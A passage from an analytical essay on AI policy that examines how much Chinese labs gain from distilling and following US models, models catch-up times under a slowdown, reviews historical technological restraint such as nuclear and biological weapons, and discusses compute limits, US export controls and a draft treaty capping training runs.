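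In all of these cases the followers knew that the goal was within reach. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. The replications are good evidence that competent teams can catch up without stealing a model, but they don't show how long the same teams would have taken to get there first. Some might not have tried. According to a source quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT.

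### How much distillation helps

Distillation is the most studied form of copying. Leading companies increasingly improve their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many failed attempts for each success. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies use more than half of their computing resources for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that collects the successful answers can train on them directly and skip most of the failed attempts. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that a follower can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask.

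Anthropic has accused Chinese competitors of doing this on a large scale. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described a report from Anthropic that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the company's models. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months. If the accusations are true, these amounts are large enough to matter. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens, from 800,000 examples, to pass much of R1's ability to smaller models. If MiniMax had 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each, it would have collected 100 billion tokens.

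DeepSeek's experiments also show the limits of distillation. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 97.3% on a mathematics test called MATH, and a distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8%. On GPQA, a harder test of scientific knowledge, R1 scored 71.5%, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.1%, and a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%. Someone who judged distillation by the mathematics test alone would greatly overrate it. To benefit fully, a follower needs a fairly large model of its own.

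Epoch AI concludes from this and similar evidence that distillation could cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) is more sceptical. It accepts that outputs from frontier models are an efficient way to start training a reasoning model, but argues that they are far from the main cause of Chinese progress and that losing them would not slow it substantially. The developer would still have to run its own reinforcement learning to go further. That objection is plausible, but starting from those outputs can save a lot of compute even if most of the work comes later.

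### Estimates of the gap with nobody to follow

The most explicit estimate comes from a model by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. ChinaTalk describes its steps:

1. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. On past trends in how capability rises with compute, this advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months.
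3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the lead, judging mainly from experiments such as DeepSeek's.
4. The remaining lead is about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch AI observes.

80,000 Hours reports that distillation in this model is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This follows if the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings and gives a 13-month lead, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Four times as many chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

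The match with the observed gap is weaker support than it looks, because it tests only the difference between the two estimates. A lead of 10 months from compute, with 3.5 months recovered by copying, would fit just as well. The result also depends on the compute ratio. An August 2026 report from the institute (IFP) used a ratio of about 10 and a lead of about eight months. At that ratio, the logarithmic rule predicts a lead of about 11 months, so copying would have to recover only three.

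That report nevertheless suggests that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the lead, a figure it takes from the American AI industry. The industry wants the government to help prevent copying, so it has an interest in blaming copying. Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who thinks the lead could almost double without distillation.

| Estimate | Gap now | Gap without copying | What it removes |
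|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 6–7 months | 13–14 months | Mainly distillation |
| IFP, August 2026 | About 8 months | About 15 months | Distillation |
| Khan | 3–6 months | Almost double | Distillation |

ChinaTalk suspects that the benefit of following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months, because followers gain from stolen secrets, published ideas and cheaper training tasks as well as from distillation. None of these estimates includes the benefit of knowing that a goal is achievable, which nobody has found a way to measure.

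### Whether scarcity makes followers more efficient

Followers might need a leader less than these estimates suggest if having few chips forces them to find better methods. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs when it runs, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A company that can't afford a huge training run has more reason to try risky ideas that would save compute than a company about to spend billions on one, which has good reason to stay with methods it trusts.

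Epoch AI doubts that this makes up for the shortage. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and some of the best ideas save more compute at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with transformers suggest. Rich companies can also hire more of the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against perhaps $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, or about two to one after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models while they had more compute than most of their rivals.

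Efficient methods also spread from followers to leaders. When DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the compute needed for some task, American companies can use it too, and a sixteenfold advantage in chips remains sixteenfold. A shortage of chips helps a follower catch up only if the methods it discovers stay secret or are of little use to companies with more chips.

Followers copy partly for convenience, which is a stronger reason to expect that they would become independent. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some Chinese laboratories distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast". ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has since banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly argued that copying could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to get ahead. If American companies slowed down, other Chinese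 companies would have the same reason to invest in original research. Estimates based on how much they copy today could then underestimate how fast they would progress after a few years of working alone.

### What happens if the leader slows to half speed

Suppose a leader is seven months ahead, measured in months of work at its current speed, and then slows to half that speed. A follower that works at the leader's old speed gains half a month of progress each month and catches up in 14 months. If the follower can manage only 0.6 of the old speed by itself, it gains a tenth of a month each month and needs 70 months. In general, if *f* and *s* are the follower's and leader's speeds as fractions of the leader's old speed, the follower catches up after 7/(*f* − *s*) months, as long as *f* is larger than *s*.

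A speed of 0.6 is about what a follower would have if it found no better algorithms. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, such a follower would have only the fivefold growth that comes from more compute. If progress depends on the logarithm of effective compute, its speed would be log 5/log 15. A follower that found half of the algorithmic improvements, measured on the same logarithmic scale, would have a speed of about 0.8. If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year rather than threefold, a follower that found none of the improvements would have a speed of about 0.4.

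The follower wouldn't slow down immediately, because it would still have seven months of the leader's work to learn from. Suppose its speed is *a* when it has nothing to copy, and that copying adds an amount proportional to the remaining gap *G*, just enough to give it full speed when the gap is seven months. While the leader works at half speed, the gap then changes each month by

d*G*/d*t* = 0.5 − *a* − (1 − *a*)*G*/7.

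| Follower's speed alone | Catch-up time if it slows at once | Catch-up time if it slows as the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 14 months | 14 months |
| 0.8 | 23 months | 18 months |
| 0.6 | 70 months | 28 months |
| 0.4 | Never | Never, but it gets to about 1 month behind |

In the last row, the follower depends on the leader too much to overtake it. Hindustan Times compares this to a water-skier, who may briefly move faster than the boat but never passes it. The leader would still lose most of its lead, which would matter if defence required more than a small one.

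The table also shows how much extra time a slowdown might give safety researchers. After 28 months at half speed, the leader would be 14 months behind where it would otherwise have been, so it could gain the extra year that Amodei wants before the follower caught up. If the follower's speed on its own were 0.8, the leader would gain only nine months. An agreement among American companies could therefore be worthwhile even without China, but its value depends heavily on how fast the follower would move on its own, which nobody has measured.

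ChinaTalk estimates that followers are 13 to 14 months behind, but that doesn't tell us how soon they would catch up if the leader slowed down. In the Institute for Progress model, losing distillation sets a follower back 6.5 months. If its compute keeps growing steadily, it could then return to full speed and, starting 13.5 months behind, catch a half-speed leader in 27 months. But if the follower also loses access to the leader's new algorithms, it would move more slowly for as long as the slowdown lasts. In the first few months, it can be hard to tell this lasting loss of speed from a one-time setback.

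Suppose the leader stops completely when it is 24 months away from advanced AI. A follower seven months behind then has 31 months of progress left to make. At full speed it gets there in 31 months, so the stop delays advanced AI by only seven months, which would support Amodei's claim of "nearly as fast". At 0.6 of full speed it needs about 52 months, and the delay is about 28 months.

How soon others catch up also depends on what the leading companies restrict. ChinaTalk estimates that limiting American companies' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, because compute has diminishing returns. Under the logarithmic rule, halving their compute would shorten the expected lead by 3.25 months, to just under 10 months. A ban on using AI for AI research could shorten it more, since Epoch AI expects that frontier companies will soon be able to widen their lead by using more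 and better models for research.

American companies could also keep improving their models but release each one six months later. Followers would then wait about six months longer to learn from each new model, and ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay the same or widen. The delay would give people more time to prepare for each model, but it wouldn't slow progress at the frontier, and the companies' most capable systems would stay out of public view for longer.

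### Evidence that would fix the follower's speed

A partial test of how much Chinese AI progress depends on distillation began in 2026. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are collecting outputs for distillation. Anthropic thinks these measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, the gap between Chinese and American models should widen over the following year. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported an estimate that the gap could grow from 3–6 months to about nine months.

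Even if the gap between American and Chinese models grows, we won't know that the defences against distillation were the reason. The American government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, reportedly delayed its releases because it had fewer chips. Chinese companies may also get round the new defences. They can buy access through resellers and still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, even if its reasoning is hidden. So if the gap stayed the same, that wouldn't prove Chinese companies could do without American models.

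ByteDance's ban on distilling other companies' models allows a cleaner test of how much distillation matters. If its models keep pace with those of Chinese rivals that still distill, direct distillation probably matters less than the Institute for Progress thinks. ByteDance is much richer than most of those rivals, so researchers would have to compare its progress before and after the ban and allow for any change in its compute. Even with the ban, ByteDance would still benefit from published American ideas.

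Researchers could measure the effect of distillation more directly by training two copies of a large model with the same total compute, but only one on a stronger model's outputs. They would need new, private tests of many skills, because the existing experiments give such different answers for mathematics and science. To learn how much followers depend on leaders' ideas, they could record how long each follower takes to reproduce capabilities that a leader has announced but neither released nor explained.

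The timing of the measurements also matters. A company that has just lost access to a leader's models may slow down sharply while it builds its own training tasks and tests, then speed up once they are ready. Its progress in the first six months would then be a poor guide to how fast it would advance if the leaders held back for years.

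## Technologies that were possible but were held back

A country that could build advanced AI on its own might still decide not to. Governments and scientists have faced similar choices about weapons, medicine and energy, and both sides of the AI dispute cite what they did. Hatz (2025) reviews such analogies and notes that writers have compared AI with fire, nuclear fission, climate change and first contact with aliens. With so many comparisons available, anyone can find one that suits their view, so it is fairer to ask the same questions about several technologies: how hard they were to build, how valuable they were, who abstained, how others enforced that restraint and how long it lasted.

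### Attempts to collect the refusals

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists valuable technologies that she thinks people have slowed over safety or ethical concerns. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Valuable technologies can also be delayed when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Grace infers that economic forces are weaker than people think. That may be true in general, but companies are already investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI.

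Her research group, AI Impacts, looked for cases more systematically in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects cases where people gave up a technology they could expect to gain a lot from, because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. A company that drops a product for fear of lawsuits would not count. The project is therefore relevant to developers who don't believe their own AI is dangerous, since others would have to restrain them against what they see as their interest.

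AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives three cases that the group has investigated:

- Geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has inhibited the experiments that would have to come first.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have saved 100,000 to a million lives and $1 trillion to $10 trillion during the COVID-19 pandemic. The group blames the incentives of ethics boards.
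- Nuclear power could be worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and 1,000 to 10,000 lives, in countries that reject or obstruct it.

These values are rough, and the geoengineering value assumes it would work without serious side effects. The group also lists cases it hasn't investigated, from genetically modified crops to nuclear explosions in construction. Maas, who studies the history of technological restraint, has gathered about 160 candidates, many of which still need analysis.

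Lists of technologies that were held back show that people don't always develop what is profitable. We can't use these lists to estimate how often people refuse, because the researchers went looking for refusals, just as Ogburn and Thomas went looking for simultaneous inventions. The lists probably undercount refusals, since a technology that nobody builds leaves few records.

### Why competition might undo a refusal

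In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, describes a mechanism called military–economic adaptationism that would make refusals hard to sustain. Societies can choose their technologies, but some choices make them richer or stronger in war. Those that choose otherwise lose wars and markets, or copy their rivals to avoid losing. Over time, this competition is enough to spread the useful technologies, even if most people would have preferred to live without them. The mechanism doesn't depend on technology having an inner logic of its own.

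Dafoe thinks the scale of analysis matters. Someone who studies a single laboratory or country will find people making real choices, but looking at many countries over centuries may reveal a pattern that none of them could have changed. On that scale, a refusal that lasts 30 years is consistent with his view.

His mechanism also depends on rivalry. Japan's gun industry dwindled for more than two centuries after its rulers ended a long period of civil war in the early 1600s, though historians dispute how far the country gave up guns. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a few decades. A country that abstains alone falls behind its rivals, but none falls behind if all serious rivals abstain together. So the mechanism is a much better argument against unilateral restraint than against an agreement that includes every capable country.

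Competition also favours only technologies that benefit their users. As Grace argues, it therefore creates no pressure to build an AI that would probably destroy its builder. But developers would have to recognise the danger before it would deter them, and many don't believe in it.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear states. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The difference doesn't measure how many states the later treaties stopped, because Kennedy was describing what might happen without successful diplomacy, and some of the countries he had in mind might never have built a bomb anyway. But dozens of countries could have built one by now, and several, including Sweden and South Korea, started programmes and gave them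 up. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

Making the material for a nuclear bomb is much harder than designing the bomb. Between 1964 and 1967, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked a few newly qualified physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and they produced a credible design. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis begins his list of what a state needs with enriched uranium or plutonium, then adds specialists, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

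The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets inspectors check that its non-nuclear members don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Sanctions penalize cheating, and American promises of protection give countries such as Germany and Japan less need for a bomb. For these countries, an ally's weapons were a fairly good substitute for their own, although Barnett and colleagues say nuclear weapons had no substitute. Restraint failed most clearly where a government felt threatened and had no such protection, or didn't trust it.

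### Biological weapons

Biological weapons need relatively little equipment, and most of it has civilian uses. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development and production. The treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

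In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992. The Soviet Union, one of the two strongest military powers, had broken the Biological Weapons Convention for almost 20 years without losing the benefits of membership.

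Most other states seem to have complied, although Iraq also ran a secret programme. Complying states gave up less than the treaty's scope suggests, because many officers doubted that germs were useful in war. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops, and the major powers already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet leadership saw more value in germ weapons, and the treaty had no means of stopping its programme.

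### Gene splicing and edited babies

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. In 1976 the American authorities issued guidelines that still forbade a few experiments, and they relaxed these rules over the next few years.

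Biologists largely respected the pause, although the technique was already spreading and the rewards were large. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978. But the pause lasted only about seven months until the Asilomar conference, or two years counting the wait for the American guidelines. The scientists knew one another, many depended on the same public funders, and they expected to resume soon. The pause is good evidence that competitors can stop briefly to agree on precautions, but it doesn't show whether they would have given up the technique for good.

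Changes to an embryo's genes pass to later generations, and dozens of countries forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. CRISPR has made the editing itself fairly easy for a trained biologist with access to a fertility clinic. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child was born later. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

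Nobody else has publicly reported such a birth. Grace points out that countries have held back from altering human genes with no explicit agreement to do so, even though it could make them more competitive. As with cloning, any competitive gain would be slow. Parents can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by having a clinic test their embryos and choosing a healthy one. We know about He's breach because he wanted credit for it. A scientist who wanted only the result might have kept quiet, so there could be other breaches we don't know about. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing, which may soon test the norm again.

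### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is different because it is hard to build and clearly useful, and because countries with similar technology made opposite choices. Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares these countries. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government decided without public or parliamentary debate to build many reactors, which eventually supplied about 70% of the country's electricity. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and had shut its four plants by 1990. A later government planned to build new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in a 2011 referendum.

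In the United States, protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and the anti-nuclear movement grew. It never won a national ban, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger isn't sure whether activists intended this or whether regulators had no incentive to get plants built.

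He estimates what Americans gave up as follows:

1. The United States uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year, and nuclear plants could plausibly replace coal for another 20% of it, or 800 million.
2. Under better rules, nuclear electricity might cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. That would save $16 billion a year.
3. Coal causes about 25 deaths per million megawatt-hours, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03. The switch would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year.
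4. At $51 a tonne, the avoided carbon dioxide would be worth about another $30 billion a year.

Most of the uncertainty about money is in the second step. If nuclear plants replaced natural gas instead of coal, Heninger finds that the direct saving would be marginal and about 2,000 deaths would be prevented. The estimate also assumes that regulation is why American plants are so expensive. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes repeated nuclear revivals that ended in construction delays and cost overruns, along with lasting concerns about safety and waste. After Congress offered subsidies in 2005, utilities proposed more than 30 reactors. According to the Cato Institute, they soon abandoned the projects that would have had to sell power in competitive markets, because those projects looked too risky even with subsidies. The American slowdown is therefore partly restraint and partly commercial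 failure, and the two are hard to separate because rules cause some of the costs.

Germany is a cleaner case because its government closed nuclear plants that were already running and mostly paid for. Heninger cites a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, which found that closing half of them added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths from air pollution each year. Avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents was worth only $0.2 billion. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, counts Germany, Italy and Taiwan among the few countries that built and ran reactors and then closed them all. Germany's case shows that a rich country can give up a valuable, working technology for political reasons, but Germany could still burn coal and import electricity, and no rival conquered it as a result.

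### Whether easy technologies are harder to hold back

| Technology | How hard to build | Value to someone who breaks ranks | Enforcement | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Hard, mainly because of the material | High for threatened states | Inspections, sanctions, alliances | Decades in most countries, with nine nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Doubtful | Treaty without inspectors | Decades in most countries, but a major Soviet breach almost at once |
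| Riskier gene splicing | Fairly easy for specialists | High | Colleagues and funders | 7 months to 2 years |
| Edited babies | Fairly easy for specialists | Low for most parents | National laws and disgrace | One known breach, in 2018 |
| Nuclear power | Hard | High in some countries | Votes, licensing and cost | Over 35 years in Italy, never in France |

Of the technologies in this section, nuclear weapons are the hardest to make and gene-edited babies the easiest, yet nine states have nuclear weapons and only one scientist is known to have edited babies. Five cases chosen for their fame can't support a statistical rule, but they suggest that demand for a technology affects whether it gets built at least as much as the difficulty of making it does.

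How easy a technology is to build affects what kind of enforcement can work. Inspectors can watch uranium because making a bomb takes a lot of scarce material and large plants. They would have much more trouble watching every laboratory that can grow bacteria, and nobody can watch every fertility clinic. When a technology is easy to build, restraint depends on people not wanting it, or on their fear of how others will react if they find out.

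### What a written recipe leaves out

Knowing how to build something also involves skills that nobody has written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy. They define tacit knowledge as what people haven't put into words, and perhaps can't, such as how to ride a bicycle. People usually acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside someone who has it, or through long trial and error.

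*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

The best evidence in Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is how slowly other countries copied the first bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Missing skills explain only part of the delay, because the Soviet Union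 was also rebuilding after the war and had to produce its own plutonium. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several British scientists had worked on it.

A later American case supports them. In the 2000s, engineers needed to make more of a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that American factories had produced in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process had survived and almost everyone who knew it had left. Recovering the process took years and many millions of dollars.

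However, MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb reasonably quickly. Anyone reinventing a weapon would also know that it could work, unlike the first builders. Uninvention is better understood as a delay of years than as a permanent barrier. Ritchie (2023) extends the idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, arguing that lasting disarmament also means unravelling the materials, skills and institutions that sustain a weapons programme.

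### How much AI knowledge could be lost

AI developers have tacit knowledge too. They learn which data to discard, how to tell when a training run is about to fail, and how to keep thousands of chips working together. When Meta trained OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. If everyone stopped training large models for 20 years, many of those skills would fade.

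But Meta also published its engineers' logbook, and much of an AI developer's work is already written down as code. Model weights are even easier to preserve. Someone who steals a bomb design still has years of work to do, but someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Dispersing the team that trained an open-weight model would therefore not uninvent it.

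Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American bomb and still needed four years to build their own. DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI announced o1, without having seen OpenAI's method. Its staff already had the relevant skills from training large models, and they did not have to make plutonium. Missing know-how seems to be a much smaller barrier to copying among experienced AI teams than it was among nuclear programmes.

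MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument also applies only if people stop practicing, and a limit on only the largest training runs wouldn't make them stop. Thousands of engineers would go on training smaller models and teaching others. They might lose some of the skills specific to enormous runs, but a capable AI model could help them recover these by diagnosing failures and writing the missing code. So although written instructions for building AI are incomplete, the unwritten skills are less likely to be lost than they were for nuclear weapons.

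### Two ways to read the record

People who doubt that AI can be restrained can argue that past restraint worked mostly in easy cases, where the inputs were scarce, the benefits doubtful or the breaches visible. They can add Barnett and colleagues' point that nuclear power had substitutes, and that the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons because it wanted them and could hide them.

Advocates of restraint can answer that it has sometimes delayed valuable technologies for decades, without a world government and without stopping everyone. Italy has done without nuclear power since 1990, although its pro-nuclear government of 2008 put the cost of that decision at over €50 billion. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons still haven't. These cases don't settle whether the conditions that made restraint easier were also essential to it. To judge whether they are essential for AI, we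 have to look at each condition separately.

AI is fairly easy to hold back for now because its inputs are scarce. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which are closer in scarcity to enriched uranium than to the bacteria biologists use, although better algorithms reduce the number needed for a given capability. But AI is harder to hold back than technologies with doubtful benefits, because companies and armies both want more capable AI and developers can earn money from it quickly. A commenter under *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that this makes AI harder to regulate than nuclear power was, because a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and might break even a few years later. The benefits would look more doubtful if governments came to fear losing control of the systems they built.

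Breaches of a limit on AI would be only partly visible. A data centre that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide, but an inspector outside can't tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A small training run or a copied file of weights would be even harder to detect. Forbidden frontier training would be harder to detect than a uranium plant but easier than a Soviet laboratory. How much harder or easier depends on how well inspectors can verify what chips are doing.

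A visible accident could increase demand for restraint. Chernobyl and Fukushima killed far fewer people than coal does, but they turned voters and governments against nuclear power within months. Heninger concludes that the public can react decisively to a warning shot, though not always wisely. AI has already had a minor warning shot, the Hugging Face attack, which helped change Amodei's mind about how fast AI should be developed.

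The cases also differ in what counts as success. Restraint on nuclear weapons began after the first countries had built them, and it limited their spread. Nine nuclear states out of nearly 200 countries is a considerable achievement by that standard. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, restraint would have to prevent even one from being built. None of the five cases shows that people can prevent the first example of a technology that powerful states badly want.

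The record is more encouraging for a delay of a year or two, which is what Amodei wants. Biologists paused their work for about that long in the 1970s, when the field was small and the main funders could punish anyone who ignored the rules. AI also has few frontier developers, but their money comes from investors who expect a return, so governments would have to apply the pressure that research funders applied to biologists.

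## Whether limits on computing power can hold while algorithms improve

Most proposals for holding back advanced AI would limit computing power, because governments can find, count and withhold chips more easily than the other things developers need. But better algorithms let developers do more with each chip, so a fixed limit gets weaker over time. How long the limit remains effective depends on how fast algorithms improve and how well governments can enforce it.

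### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare compute with the two other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it for almost nothing. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Sastry and colleagues find that compute is easier to govern because it is:

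- Detectable: training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.
- Excludable: two developers can't use the same computing power at the same time, and whoever holds a chip can disconnect an unwanted user.
- Countable: inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each type works, whereas nobody can easily measure talent.
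- Made by few suppliers: Nvidia designs over 90% of the AI processors in data centres, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

A government that can block sales by any of these suppliers can restrict a whole country's AI industry. Supply may not stay this concentrated, because China is building its own supply chain, but ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

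Because people can easily copy a trained model's weights, Sastry and colleagues think governments should regulate how developers build frontier models as well as how people use them. They don't recommend a particular limit on computing power, and they list better algorithms among the things that could make such a limit ineffective.

### What American export controls now cover

American export controls are the main limit on compute in force today, but they restrict rivals and leave American companies free to train models of any size. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. In December 2024, BIS added controls on more chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens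 Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The Biden administration then published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Chinese companies could still rent advanced American chips in other countries until 19 November 2026, when a new rule began to restrict this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know provides a company based in China, or in certain other countries, with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a chip that researchers use as a yardstick, counts as 15,824 units, so the limit is about 758 H100s. The rule adds up the processing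 performance of linked data centres that share work, which makes it harder for a customer to split a large job among several small sites.

The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Exports to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies can still export with a licence, and BIS will consider applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case.

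Amodei's remark that export controls "mostly just work" is therefore too generous. They have helped to preserve a large American advantage in chips, but officials have had to keep closing gaps. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that American agencies are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, but Nvidia didn't put Megaspeed on its no-sell list until June 2025. The new rule may also face legal challenges. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

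### A draft treaty that would cap training

A global limit would have to restrict the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

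The main limits depend on how many operations a developer uses for training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved methods and get permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ | Forbidden |

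The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the compute used to train many existing models. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and they count 50 to 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but the stricter limit on further training would keep developers from improving them much.

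To enforce the cap, governments would have to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to fit the training limits. They assume that an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in a low-precision number format. At that speed, 16 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years, or 32 chip-years, to reach the cap of 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore train small models easily but would need a long time to train one at the cap.

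Inside declared facilities, inspectors would check that operators were running existing models rather than training forbidden ones. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the reported work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

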